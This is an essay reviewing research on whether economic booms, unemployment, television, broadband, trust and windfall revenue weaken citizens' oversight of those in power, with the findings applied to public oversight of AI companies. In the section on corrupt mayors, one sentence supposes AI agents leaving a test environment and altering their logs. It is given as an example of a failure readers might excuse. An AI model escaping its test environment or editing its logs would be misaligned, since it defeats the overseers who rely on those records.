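The unemployed are a small minority even in a recession, and job losses seem to affect other people differently. Burden and Wichowsky (2014) found in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* that higher unemployment brings more Americans to the polls. *Unemployment and voter turnout*, a summary of a 2012 version of the research by The Journalist's Resource, reports that a state's turnout in presidential elections rose by 1 point for every 2-point increase in its unemployment rate. Unemployed people still voted less than people with jobs. Since a 2-point increase puts only one worker in fifty out of a job, most of the extra voters were probably people who still had work and feared losing it.

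This result may not contradict the finding that local employment had no effect on presidential turnout, because the two studies measured different things. Charles and Stephens compared counties within the same state, which cancels out anything that affected the whole state. Burden and Wichowsky found that the state's unemployment rate mattered more than the county's, perhaps because the state figure is the one in the news and voters responded more to what they heard about the economy than to conditions in their own town.

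An Italian study fits less easily with the idea that good times draw people away from politics. Mele and Pietropaoli (2025), in *Local labour market conditions and electoral behaviour*, compared local areas across four national elections between 2008 and 2022. A 1-point fall in the employment rate raised turnout by 0.76 points and cut the governing parties' share of the vote by 0.80 points. Where employment rose, they found no significant change. If comfort or busyness kept people from voting, turnout should have fallen there. But these were national elections, and busier Americans also kept voting for president.

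Together with the American results, this suggests that losses raise turnout more reliably than gains lower it. A boom might therefore have little effect on turnout in national elections, while a crash might raise it. The public would then be most alert after the industry had got into trouble, when companies and governments had already made many of the decisions that needed watching.

### Fewer hours or fewer jobs

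Retirement frees as much time as unemployment, usually without the shame. Older people tend to vote at high rates, but they have had decades to form the habit, so it is more useful to compare the same people before and after they stop work. Poliscidata, a site that summarises political science research, describes a study that did this for local public employees. While working, they were 1 to 3 points more likely to vote than private-sector employees, and most of that advantage disappeared when they retired. This suggests that something about the job encouraged them to vote and that the effect did not last long after they left, but it doesn't show whether retirement raises or lowers voting in general.

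Civic skills are an unlikely explanation, because people don't lose skills such as chairing a meeting as soon as they retire. The advantage was greatest among people whose public-sector job was in the municipality where they lived. They may have heard about local politics from colleagues every day, or they may have been voting to protect their own department's budget. Either way, the result adds to the resource model, which treats work mainly as a place to learn skills. Work may also keep reminding people why politics matters to them, and those reminders would stop as soon as AI took over the job, even if the skills lasted for years.

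Unions teach their members to run meetings and negotiate, and tell them when an election affects them and whom to blame for a layoff. That message made unemployed people in the 2016 experiment more willing to vote. But a union whose members have lost their jobs to AI also loses their dues and can no longer threaten to strike. It would have less money to reach people just as more of them were at home.

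So it matters how free time is shared out. Suppose AI cut human work by two-fifths. If everyone went from working five days a week to three, they would keep their colleagues and unions and gain two free days. If instead three people in five kept working five days and the other two had no job, total free time would be the same, but two-fifths of the workforce would lose those connections. The evidence about unemployment suggests that the second arrangement would be worse for participation, even if everyone had the same income.

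A trial of a shorter work week at full pay would test the effect of free time better than studies of unemployment or retirement do, because participants would keep their income and coworkers. Researchers would need to record whether participants went to public meetings, complained to officials or followed the news, in addition to how well they slept.

### Television

The answer depends only partly on working hours, since people can take up a new entertainment without gaining any free time. Television is the best-studied example. By 1960, 87% of American households had a set, and they watched an average of five and a half hours a day. Some people in the industry had expected television to give Americans a clearer understanding of public affairs.

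*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) estimates that television lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2% per decade, which would explain half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Television reached some American cities more than ten years before others, and the paper compares similar counties that got it at different times. Large, rich cities generally got it first, which would bias a simple comparison, but a wartime ban on building stations and a later freeze on licences made the timing partly a matter of luck, and signals from the big cities also reached small rural counties.

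Gentzkow argues that television lowered voter turnout by replacing newspapers and radio, which carried more political news, especially about local races. Few people are likely to have missed an election because they were watching television. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress. A generation earlier, radio seems to have raised turnout in elections for governor. Gentzkow suggests that radio displaced fewer newspapers because people could read while they listened. New entertainment therefore need not harm political vigilance, and much depends on which source of news people give up for it.

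This is in some tension with Charles and Stephens, who assume that unemployed people learn about politics from their extra hours of television. Both claims could be true. A worker who swaps her newspaper for a comedy show learns less about politics, while someone with a free afternoon has time for both and can leave the set on for the news. But leaving the set on only helps if the news is hard to avoid. The last survey Charles and Stephens used to follow individuals dates from 1996, when most households had only recently gained much choice of what to watch.

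### More choice

In *News vs. entertainment* (2005), the political scientist Markus Prior studied what happened when people could avoid the news. He asked Americans how much they liked news compared with other kinds of programme, then asked the same people a year later what they knew about politics and whether they had voted. Among those with neither cable television nor the internet, liking news made little difference to how much they knew or whether they voted. They had few channels, so people who preferred entertainment often saw the news anyway.

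Among people with both cable and the internet, the keenest news fans knew about 27% more about politics than those who disliked news, a bigger gap than the one between the most and least educated. Just over half of the sample disliked news or were indifferent to it, and having both technologies lowered their predicted chance of voting in the 2002 congressional election from about 69% to 64%. For the roughly 30% who ranked news among their three favourite genres, it raised the chance from about 65% to 82%. Weighted by group size, these changes raise average turnout by about 3 points. On these figures, choice left more of the voting and political knowledge to people who already enjoyed politics, but did not make the public less active overall.

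The pattern may be peculiar to the United States. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021), in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, studied 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, when the share of people using the internet every day rose from 7% to more than 80%. In most of these countries, they found no sign that inequality in political knowledge was increasing. They suggest that people stick to a few familiar sources and come across news by accident on social media.

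Entertainment can affect more than knowledge and turnout. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) studied Mediaset, the Italian commercial network that Silvio Berlusconi built up in the early 1980s. It showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991. In 1985 its signal reached about half the population, and hills blocked it in some places but not in others nearby. The study compared similar municipalities that had stronger or weaker signals at that time, years before Berlusconi entered politics.

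Places in Italy that received Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels early gave his party about 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and the difference lasted until 2008. The difference was close to 10 points among people who had been under 10 or at least 55 when the channels arrived. Durante and colleagues found that those who had watched as children did worse in adult tests of literacy and numeracy, were less interested in politics and belonged to fewer voluntary associations. This is some of the best support for the view that comfort erodes political vigilance, because it covers attention and participation between elections as well as voting. But Mediaset did not make Italians richer or give them more free time, so the cause was entertainment, not comfort in general.

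### Broadband

Broadband gave people both more news and more entertainment, and its effects on turnout are mixed. In *E-lections*, Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014) compared West German municipalities that got broadband with otherwise similar ones that had to wait for it. Almost a third had to wait because their old telephone wires could not carry a strong enough signal. Between 2004 and 2008, broadband lowered turnout in West Germany but not in the East. In an earlier version of the study, they described the effect as small.

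In Germany, broadband reduced turnout mainly in state and federal elections, whereas American television had reduced it most in local races. This difference makes sense if turnout fell because people got less news, since German broadband replaced television, the main source of news about non-local politics, but not newspapers. People with broadband also seemed to spend more time on entertainment. In Britain, the economists Alessandro Gavazza, Mattia Nardotto and Tommaso Valletti found that broadband displaced newspapers and radio, and that turnout fell in local elections, most of all among younger and less educated people. They also found suggestive evidence that councils in places with more broadband spent less, particularly on services for the less educated, which would mean that politicians noticed which voters had stopped paying attention.

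Poy and Schueller (2016), in *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era*, found by contrast that a local programme to extend broadband raised turnout in national parliamentary elections. Social media may partly explain the difference, since the German data come from a time when campaigns there hardly used it. The internet lets a small group organise a protest with few resources, and people who would never look for a meeting may hear about one from a friend. If social media does explain the difference, the early losses are a poor guide to what came later, although the two studies also differ in place and method.

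### Hours saved by AI

AI could both free people's time and supply the entertainment that fills it, but it may only supply the entertainment. An employee whose AI assistant cuts a four-hour report to one hour gains three free hours only if her manager doesn't fill them with more work. If managers do, an AI boom would raise output and perhaps pay, but workers would be as busy as people in the oil counties and have an even better choice of things to watch at home.

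Even when people gain time, AI-made entertainment could make political news easier to miss than cable did. A viewer who gets exactly the drama she asks for can watch it without seeing an item about the state legislature. People who spend the evening alone with an AI companion also miss the news their friends post on social media. But someone curious about a planned data centre could get a clearer explanation from a chatbot than from her local newspaper. This would probably help people who already like news, as cable and the internet did in Prior's study, and do much less for everyone else.

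Television and early broadband are imperfect analogies for AI, and most of their measured effects on turnout were modest. But one finding from Italy applies rather directly. Older viewers who were attached to Mediaset's entertainment went on to watch its news, which began in 1991 and favoured Berlusconi. Someone attached to an AI companion may likewise ask it to explain a proposed law on AI companions, and the company that built it would have a commercial interest in the answer.

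## Do good times make people trust and forgive those in power?

Even citizens with the time to follow politics may be more lenient with people in power when the economy is doing well. They might become less suspicious, or they might stay suspicious but be less willing to punish misconduct because it seems to matter less while most people are prospering.

### Trust in booms and slumps

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in *Trust in Public Institutions over the Business Cycle* (2011) that Americans' confidence in institutions such as government, banks and business tends to fall in slumps and recover in good times. Countries where unemployment rose most in the Great Recession also lost the most confidence, especially in government and the financial sector. The pattern was similar across American states, but the effects were much smaller. This may be because people respond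 mainly to news about the national economy, or because other events of those years, such as the bank bailouts, caused part of the decline in confidence.

The European debt crisis seems to have had similar effects. In *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (2017), Yann Algan, Sergei Guriev and colleagues compared European regions and found that trust in national and European political institutions fell as unemployment rose, while people's trust in one another changed little or not at all.

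Both studies are mostly about a crash, and trust may not rise in a long boom as much as it falls in a slump. Trust also seems to depend more on how the economy is changing than on how rich people already are. Average income in the United States has more than doubled since the mid-1960s, but far fewer Americans trust the federal government now. So an AI-driven boom could raise trust for some years, but trust might not stay high once people were used to abundance.

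Higher trust wouldn't necessarily be bad for oversight. A government that had managed the economy well would deserve some of it, and an agency with a bigger budget might do its job better. But people might also trust an institution more because they had stopped checking on it, or because they knew about its failings and no longer minded. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would first need a measure of the institution's conduct that didn't depend on public opinion. They could then show the same evidence of misconduct to randomly chosen people in good times and in bad. The evidence should lower trust if people had simply stopped checking, but not if they had decided to overlook misconduct.

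In Latin American surveys, suspicion of corruption seems to follow the economy even when officials demand bribes about as often as before. Rosas and Manzetti's *Reassessing the Trade-off Hypothesis* (2015) found that growth, inflation and unemployment predicted well how much corruption people thought there was, but did not predict how many people said a public employee had tried to extort a bribe in the past year. According to the Inter-American Development Bank article *When the Economy Booms, So Do Corruption and Impunity* (2025), Latin Americans who think the economy has got worse are much more likely to say that most politicians are corrupt. However, politicians may misbehave in ways that a question about bribes doesn't pick up.

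### Corrupt mayors

Several experiments have asked people to judge an invented politician, which lets researchers change the economy while keeping the misconduct the same. Klašnja's *Corruption and Democracy* describes one that he and Joshua Tucker published in 2013. They told people in Sweden and Moldova about a corrupt mayor of an average town where the economy was either growing strongly or struggling. Swedes withdrew support from the mayor in both cases, but Moldovans did so only when the economy was struggling.

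Klašnja's explanation is that voters in poorer democracies have more urgent concerns. If the government is building wells, roads and schools, they may overlook the prime minister's new villa. If so, abundance should make people less forgiving, as the prosperity view predicts, because they no longer need to tolerate a corrupt politician to get a road. But Sweden also has much less corruption than Moldova, so a Swede who rejects one mayor can expect to find an honest replacement. A comparison of two countries can't show whether wealth or lower corruption makes voters less forgiving.

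The Swedes' firmness also depended on how the researchers described the offence. For *Roba Pero Hace?*, named after a Latin American saying about politicians who steal but get things done, Esaiasson and Muñoz (2014) ran a similar experiment in Sweden and Spain with milder wording. They described a mayor accused of favouring local developers with close ties to his party, without mentioning bribery, and varied whether the town had done very well under him. In both countries, people preferred a corrupt but competent mayor to an honest but less competent one. They also judged the same accusation less serious when the mayor was competent. Esaiasson and Muñoz think this judgement spares people the discomfort of supporting someone they believe has done something seriously wrong.

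This matters for AI because few failures at AI companies can be described with a word as damning as "bribery". A report that some agents left a test environment and altered their logs doesn't describe an obvious crime, so a reader who likes the company's products can easily decide that the incident wasn't serious.

### Presidents and scandals

Surveys about real leaders show a similar pattern. Zechmeister and Zizumbo-Colunga (2010), in *El costo político de la corrupción*, used interviews with about 37,000 people in 24 Latin American and Caribbean countries to predict how people would rate their president or prime minister from 0 to 100. Among people with the bleakest view of the national economy, the predicted rating fell from 44 for those who saw the least corruption to 36 for those who saw the most. Among people with the rosiest view, it fell only from 70 to 69. Few respondents held views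 this extreme, but the economy mattered far more than corruption did. People who saw the most corruption and the best economy were predicted to rate their leader about 25 points higher than people who saw the least corruption and the worst economy.

Their later article, *The Varying Political Toll of Concerns About Corruption* (2013), found the same pattern in 19 presidential systems, including when it used a regional measure of the economy. People's own finances made less difference. If the same is true in an AI-driven boom, politicians could benefit from a widespread belief that the country is doing well, even among households that haven't gained much.

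Rosas and Manzetti object that this kind of study relies on opinions that affect one another. Someone who dislikes the president is likely to call him corrupt for that reason, and may well call the economy bad too. So they compared people who said someone had tried to extort a bribe from them with people who didn't, using 83 surveys covering more than 141,000 people in 18 countries. The roughly 6% who reported an attempt were more likely to disapprove of the president whether the economy was good or bad, and growth made no difference. Rosas and Manzetti conclude that voters don't simply trade honesty for prosperity.

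They did find that high inflation made the victims' disapproval stronger, which fits the idea that hardship increases the penalty. They estimated that the approval gap between victims and others was larger with 20% inflation, as in Venezuela in 2008, than with 3%, as in Panama in 2006. But the effect of inflation disappeared when they left out the Venezuelan surveys. They would keep those surveys in because they see no reason why Venezuelans would react to inflation differently from anyone else. Even so, a finding that depends on one country is weak support for a general rule.

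People whom officials have tried to extort also have a personal grievance, whereas most people learn about misconduct from the news. *Cushioning the Fall* (Carlin, Love and Martínez-Gallardo, 2014) examined scandals under 84 Latin American presidential administrations. Scandals seemed to hurt a president's approval only when inflation and unemployment were high. The two studies are compatible if people punish misconduct they experience themselves whatever the state of the economy, but punish misconduct they hear about mainly when times are hard. Most citizens would only hear about a failure inside an AI company, so the second study is probably the better guide to how they would react.

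Growth alone did not protect presidents from the effects of corruption in either study. Unemployment and prices seemed to matter, if anything did. An AI-driven boom could bring both fast growth and heavy job losses, in which case the public might be no more forgiving than in a recession. Forgiveness seems more likely in a general abundance, where prices are stable and people have either work or a secure income without it.

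### Stealing in a laboratory boom

Surveys can show that people are more forgiving in good times, but not whether politicians take advantage of it. *Why Do Politicians Get Away with Corruption in Good Economic Times?* (Barinas-Forero and Scartascini, 2025) tested for both behaviors in an experiment with 800 university students in Bogotá. Some played politicians, who could steal tax money, and others played citizens, who could pay to punish them.

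The experiment rests on a simple model of when a citizen will punish. An earlier version of the study, *Corruption and Political Accountability under Economic Shocks* (2024), sets it out in full. Slightly rearranged, the rule is that she punishes if

(α − Θ)λ > κ

Here α is how much she values holding politicians to account, Θ is the amount of public goods she has received, λ is how likely she thinks it is that the politician stole, and κ is how burdensome it is for her to punish him. In good times public goods are cheaper to produce, so Θ rises and the left side falls. She has less reason to punish the politician even if she is certain that he stole. This is the comfort view's satisfaction mechanism in mathematical form. The politician expects her to have less reason to punish him, so he steals unless he gets enough satisfaction from being honest.

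In the game, each citizen started with 100 points and paid 40 in tax to a politician, who had a salary of 120. He could spend all 40 on public goods or spend 20 and keep the rest. Each unit of public goods was worth 30 points to the citizen and cost 20 points in bad times or 10 in good times. A computer, standing in for the national government, then sometimes spent another 20 points on public goods. The citizen knew the price of a unit and saw how many units she got, but not who had paid for them. She could then spend 30 points to cut the politician's salary by 40. The students played five rounds, with a new partner each time.

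Suppose the computer adds nothing. In bad times, an honest politician provides two units, leaving the citizen with 120 points, and a thief provides one, leaving her with 90. In good times, an honest politician provides four units, leaving her with 180, and a thief provides two, leaving her with 120. She loses twice as much to theft in good times, but still ends up with as many points as she would under an honest politician in bad times.

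The main results of the full study were:

| | Good times | Bad times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians who stole | 59% | 51% |
| Citizens who punished | 15.4% | 16% |
| Punishment that thieves expected | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Punishment that honest politicians expected | 6.5% | 11% |

So theft rose in good times, but punishment did not. Citizens responded mainly to how much they received, punishing 36% of the time when they got the lowest possible amount, about 10% when they got the middle amount, and 3 to 6% when they got the highest.

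Barinas-Forero and Scartascini conclude that booms make corruption harder to detect, but the game doesn't test this, because the citizens knew the price. The lowest amount, one unit in bad times or two in good times, proved that the politician had stolen, and the middle amount left citizens equally unsure in good times and bad. The conclusion is still plausible in real life, where few people know what a school should cost.

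It is also not clear that politicians stole more in good times because they expected less punishment. In bad times, those who stole thought punishment was 23.6 percentage points more likely than honest politicians did. In good times, the gap was 21.8 percentage points. Since punishment took away 40 points of salary, the expected penalty for stealing was about 9.4 points in bad times and 8.7 in good times. Stealing brought in 20 points, so it was profitable on average in both, by a similar amount. This is a rough calculation, because the thieves and the honest politicians were partly different people and the students guessed the likelihood of punishment after deciding whether to steal. Another possible explanation is that stealing felt less harmful when the citizen would still get a decent amount.

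The stable rate of punishment is also weaker evidence against the comfort view than it looks, because the model itself predicts almost no change in punishment in this game. With the game's numbers in the formula, a citizen certain of theft would punish if α was above 31 in bad times or above 32 in good times.

Two findings about citizens' beliefs may matter more for AI. In the 2024 version, which covered the first 541 students, citizens trusted politicians more in good times, expecting theft to be about 8 percentage points less common, although theft was actually more common then. In the full study, citizens who got the lowest amount, which proved theft, punished their politician 48% of the time if they had expected him to be honest, compared with 26% if they had expected him to steal. A public that widely distrusts AI companies might likewise do little about a proven failure because it had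 expected one.

### Survey answers and real votes

People lose nothing by rejecting a corrupt mayor in a survey, and they may want to look principled. A real voter might have to give up a party she likes or a mayor who got the road repaired. When researchers have given real voters information about corrupt candidates before an election, the effects have usually been much smaller than in surveys, though some voters may not have noticed the information. People therefore probably punish corruption less than the surveys suggest, but we can't infer from this whether the surveys also exaggerate the difference between good times and bad.

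Spanish local elections provide some evidence from actual votes. Esaiasson and Muñoz describe La Vall d'Alba, a town of 3,000 people whose mayor received 13 properties from neighbours and sold some for a large sum after the land was reclassified for building. He had also brought the town a high school, a medical centre, an indoor pool and a bullring. At the next election his party won 71% of the vote, its best result ever. In a wider study of Spanish local elections, Pablo Fernández-Vázquez and colleagues found that voters did not punish mayors for corruption that could plausibly have helped the local economy, such as illegal building deals. Mayors lost many votes when the corruption clearly left the town worse off.

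If people judge AI companies in the same way, they might forgive a firm for launching a useful product before finishing its safety tests, since they would share in the benefit. They would be less likely to forgive it for overcharging hospitals. Good oversight would require the opposite, because the risk of a serious accident comes mostly from launching products before they are fully tested.

Almost none of this research tests whether rich people are more forgiving than poor people. In one exception, an experiment in Brazil, Matthew Winters and Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro told participants plainly that a mayor took bribes. Most refused to support him however many public works he had completed, and only the wealthiest showed some willingness to overlook the bribes. This weakly supports the comfort view, but wealthy Brazilians differ from poor ones in many ways besides income.

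Voters also need someone else to vote for. Klašnja found that a series of scandals involving six cabinet ministers in Slovakia did not make corruption more important to voters, but that it became more important when a new anti-corruption party entered the race. Likewise, a scandal at an AI company might have little effect on an election unless a party campaigned on AI oversight.

### Who would get the credit for an AI boom

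Politicians benefit from a good economy because voters think they had something to do with it. Voters believe this less when growth plainly comes from elsewhere. Rosas and Manzetti expected growth to matter little in their surveys because much of it came from a worldwide commodities boom, which Latin American governments did not control. They cite research suggesting that voters hold governments less responsible for growth as economies become more open to trade. In most countries, growth from an AI boom would also come from abroad, so their governments might get less credit for it than the American government would. They would probably still get some credit, since even OpenResearch's privately funded cash made recipients slightly fonder of their governor.

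Whether people would credit the developers is less clear. Stevenson and Wolfers found that confidence in business also rises and falls with the economy, which suggests that companies in general get some goodwill in good times. AI developers are well placed to get it because many people use their products every day and know their names. But much of the benefit would reach people through someone else. A patient who gets a quick and accurate diagnosis could thank the doctor, the hospital, the health ministry or the company that built the system. Citizens in the Colombian game similarly couldn't tell which level of government had paid for their public goods. People who did well might also credit themselves, as some of OpenResearch's recipients perhaps did.

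Even voters who feel no gratitude towards AI developers might let them escape punishment for fear of ending the boom. Voters can replace a mayor and expect the local economy to carry on, but they may not expect that if they penalise the company behind their prosperity. This fear should be weaker when several firms offer similar systems, because a regulator could then suspend one without stopping the boom. If a single developer were far ahead, the public would have more reason to watch it but more to lose by punishing it.

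Those who get credit for good times can also get blamed for bad ones. In the Great Recession, the public lost confidence in banks fastest in the countries where unemployment rose most. AI developers that had spent years taking credit for a boom would find it hard to deny responsibility for a crash.

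## Do people watch public money less closely when they did not pay it?

A voter who forgives a corrupt mayor because her town is thriving has usually helped pay for his projects through taxes. According to rentier state theory, she would watch him even less closely if the money came from oil. Some researchers have tested this by comparing the histories of countries with and without oil, and others have run experiments on how citizens treat tax money and windfall revenue. The country studies are closer in scale to a state funded by AI profits, but only the experiments measure what citizens do.

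### Oil and democracy across countries

Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic than others. But Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can mislead here, as it can with income. In a 2011 article, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006 and controlling for its fixed characteristics. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also looked separately at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in only eight of these countries and to improve in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

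Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. For most of those two centuries, few governments lived on oil money, so those years can't test the theory. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

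One of their models, leaving aside some controls, is

d(i,t) = α·d(i,t−1) + β·oil(i,t−1) + γ·oil(i,t−1)·after(t) + μ(t) + δ(i) + u(i,t)

Here d(i,t), μ(t), δ(i) and u(i,t) mean the same as in the model of income and democracy, except that the democracy score runs from 0 to 100. oil(i,t−1) is a country's oil income per person a year earlier, and after(t) is 0 up to 1980 and 1 from 1981. The effect of oil is β up to 1980 and β + γ from 1981. Haber and Menaldo left out the γ term, so they estimated a single average effect for a period in which the effect may have changed. When Andersen and Ross included the term, γ was negative and statistically significant.

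They also object to judging the 53 countries by their own histories. Suppose an oil state's score rises from 20 to 35 while similar countries without oil go from 20 to 60. The oil state improved, but the comparison suggests that oil held it back. Something like this seems to have happened after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate, but after 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it.

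The size of the effect is much less certain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by about 1 point over five years. If it came in 1984, the estimated drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. Six of the eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960 lie around the Persian Gulf, so a simple comparison of averages may partly reflect that region's politics. The statistical models do, however, control for the spread of democracy within regions.

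The main limitation for rich democracies is that the effect concerns dictatorships. Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil helps autocrats stay in power but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Their history still suggests that the effect depends on who receives the money. If AI developers kept most of their profits, as the oil companies once did, governments would not become rentier states, though this could cause other problems. The comparison with oil would be closer if governments took a large share. *Oil Nontax Revenue and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* suggests that oil may differ from other non-tax revenues only in how much it brings in.

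None of this shows that citizens watch less. A dictator with oil money can pay off his rivals and hire more police even while the public watches him closely.

### A pretend tax in Indonesia

Laura Paler tested the claim about citizens directly. In 2010, shortly before a local election, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in Blora, a poor district of Java. The district got most of its budget from the central government and was expecting a lot of oil and gas money. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports the main results, and her dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), describes the experiment in detail.

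Each participant earned a small sum for taking part, worth about half a day's farm wages, and practised dividing it among household expenses. In the tax group, the canvasser took 4,000 of the participant's 14,000 rupiah as a pretend tax and combined it with 6,000 from another pot to represent the district's budget. The windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah and kept it all. The canvasser showed them a separate 10,000 representing the budget, of which 8,000 stood for central transfers, oil and similar revenue. Both groups therefore kept 10,000 rupiah and saw a budget of 10,000. Afterwards, the tax group believed on average that 38% of the district's revenue came from taxes, while the windfall group believed that 10% did.

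Half of each group also learned how the district had spent its money. Only about 30% went to programmes and services for citizens, whereas people had guessed about 55%.

In the tax group, 81% said they wanted to learn more about the budget, compared with 76% in the windfall group. Participants could also mail a postcard saying either that they were satisfied with the district government or that they wanted it to do better, which meant walking to a mailbox about ten minutes away on average. The two groups were equally likely to mail one, but their messages differed. The table gives the percentage who asked for better government minus the percentage who said they were satisfied.

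| | Windfall group | Tax group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not see the spending figures | 71 | 77 |
| Saw the spending figures | 78 | 75 |

Without the figures, the tax group was more critical by 6 points. The figures made the windfall group about as critical as the tax group already was, and the remaining difference of 3 points could easily be chance. So people who thought of the budget as a windfall did mind waste once they heard about it. But they were still less curious. Among people who had seen the figures, 79% of the windfall group wanted to learn more about the budget, compared with 85% of the tax group. A public that lives on windfalls might therefore react to reported problems as strongly as taxpayers do, but make less effort to look for them.

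These effects are small, and it takes no effort to tell a canvasser that you are interested in the budget. About 90% of survey respondents in each group agreed that people should pay more attention to the district government.

Loomas and colleagues later reran Paler's analysis using her data and code. Seven of the eight claims they checked came out the same, at least approximately. An online atlas of replications records this result as a failure, which is misleading. The rerun is reassuring about the calculations, but the atlas lists no attempt to repeat the experiment with new people, which would be a harder test.

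Paler also looked into why the pretend tax had an effect. The tax group trusted the government no less and was no more likely to say that citizens have power over it, although the leverage view would suggest that taxpayers feel the government depends on them. The group was slightly more likely to say that the money in the budget belonged to citizens (80%, compared with 77%) and that the budget was relevant to their daily lives (89%, compared with 84%). Paler concluded that the exercise had given them a stronger sense of owning the money.

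### A real tax in Congo

In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began collecting property tax door to door. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit first. Most residents had never had to register with the state or pay it a formal tax. The collectors wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked for the money on the spot. Compliance rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

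Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) examined whether the collectors' visits also made people more politically active. The government held town hall meetings and put a box in the city centre where residents could leave anonymous evaluations of its work. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a meeting or submit an evaluation, an increase of 31% over the other neighbourhoods. Participating took much more commitment than answering a survey, since the average participant gave up roughly a day's household income in travel costs and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading, although it was measured an average of eight months after the visits.

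Residents on the tax register participated more. Parting with money can't explain this, because few residents paid and those who did were no more active than those who didn't. Weigel thinks people were mainly bargaining. Most comments at the meetings demanded public works or more of a say in return for future taxes. One resident complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhoods and asked, "so why should we pay?" But some people who had already paid also came, and they had nothing left to withhold that year.

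The visits may also have convinced residents that the government was capable enough to be worth talking to. People in the taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that it collected more revenue and lost less of it to theft, and they expected it to provide more. Trust and participation were both higher, which is the opposite of what one would expect if trusting citizens stop watching. However, some of their attention may have shifted away from the city chiefs who provide local services, because they also reported less contact with them.

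This is the best experimental support for the leverage view. When a state asks people for money, they can refuse. That could also explain why the Indonesians felt no more powerful than before, since the canvasser took their tax without giving them a chance to refuse.

### When the source makes no difference

A counterexample comes from Ghana and Uganda, where a team led by Brandon de la Cuesta told representative samples of citizens about government revenue from taxes, oil or foreign aid, then gave them the chance to sign a petition and donate money to have it scrutinised. About half took action, and they were no more likely to do so for tax money than for oil or aid money. *Taxation without representation* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2017) reports that this was true even among people who were richer, better educated or paying tax themselves. The published version, *Oil and Aid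 Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), adds that members of parliament saw no difference either. The team had surveyed more than 500 of them, according to a 2018 draft, *On Revenues and Accountability*.

The paper's proposed explanation is that value-added tax makes it hard for people to see how much tax they pay, and that Ghanaians and Ugandans feel strongly that all public money is theirs, including oil revenue and aid. People did react to who handled the money, demanding more accountability for aid that went to non-governmental organisations than for revenue that went to the government.

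If people watch public money more closely because they feel they own it, researchers should be able to create that feeling without a tax. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Owning It*, using a game in Uganda. One player, the Leader, divided a fund of 10 units between himself and another player, the Citizen. The Citizen decided in advance the smallest share she would accept. If she got less, she paid 1 unit to take 4 from the Leader. They played only once, so punishing him brought her no future benefit.

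In the tax version, the Citizen started with 10 units and paid 5, which the researchers doubled to create the fund. In the windfall versions, she started with 5 and the fund came from oil, aid or an unspecified grant. Paying the tax raised the amount she insisted on by 0.42 units. In other versions, the researchers told her that 5 of the 10 units in an oil or aid fund were her share, although she never held them. This raised the amount by 0.44 units for oil and 0.40 for aid, about as much as the tax did. Telling her that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans had no effect.

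It is less certain that a feeling of ownership produced these results. Players who felt more strongly that the fund was theirs insisted on a larger share, but they were asked about ownership after playing five rounds with different Leaders. A player who had just punished several Leaders might say the money was hers to justify the punishment. Telling people their share of the oil fund also made them more demanding, but it did not clearly increase their reported sense of ownership. De la Cuesta and colleagues attribute this to a cruder survey question.

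In the online experiment in Sjursen's *Accountability and taxation*, a tax made people demand more accountability only if they had earned the money by working and had held it before handing it over. This supports the traditional view that people become watchful because they lose their own earnings. The Ugandan players had neither earned nor held the oil money, but telling them their share still made them more demanding. Perhaps earning money and being told that a share of it is yours both make it feel like your own. The games also differed in many details, so it is hard to be sure.

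### Taking the idea outside the laboratory

In real politics, it has been harder to get people to act on a sense of ownership. De la Cuesta and colleagues also ran an experiment within a national survey in Uganda. They gave people figures on the country's oil or aid revenue and helped them imagine what it could have bought for them. According to a later review by Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, this increased people's sense of ownership but had no significant effect on what they did, except within a subgroup.

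Alvarado and colleagues ran their own experiment with 1,950 people in Peruvian mining districts. They chose places where local taxes and mining fees brought in similar amounts, so they could truthfully describe the same sum as coming from either. People felt slightly more ownership of the money when told it came from taxes, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Reminding them that villagers like themselves paid those taxes may have strengthened the feeling a little. Describing the mining fees as compensation for local people had no clear effect. This fits the Ugandan game, in which a general statement that oil belonged to everyone also had no clear effect.

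Participants could give up a tenth of their payment for taking part to send the mayor a message about how to spend the budget. About 12% did, and the share was similar whatever they had heard. Alvarado and colleagues report that people who heard the reminder about taxes and said they felt ownership were more interested in monitoring the budget than the whole control group, which included people who felt no ownership. But people with a strong sense of ownership were more interested anyway, so this comparison would probably show a difference even if the reminder did nothing.

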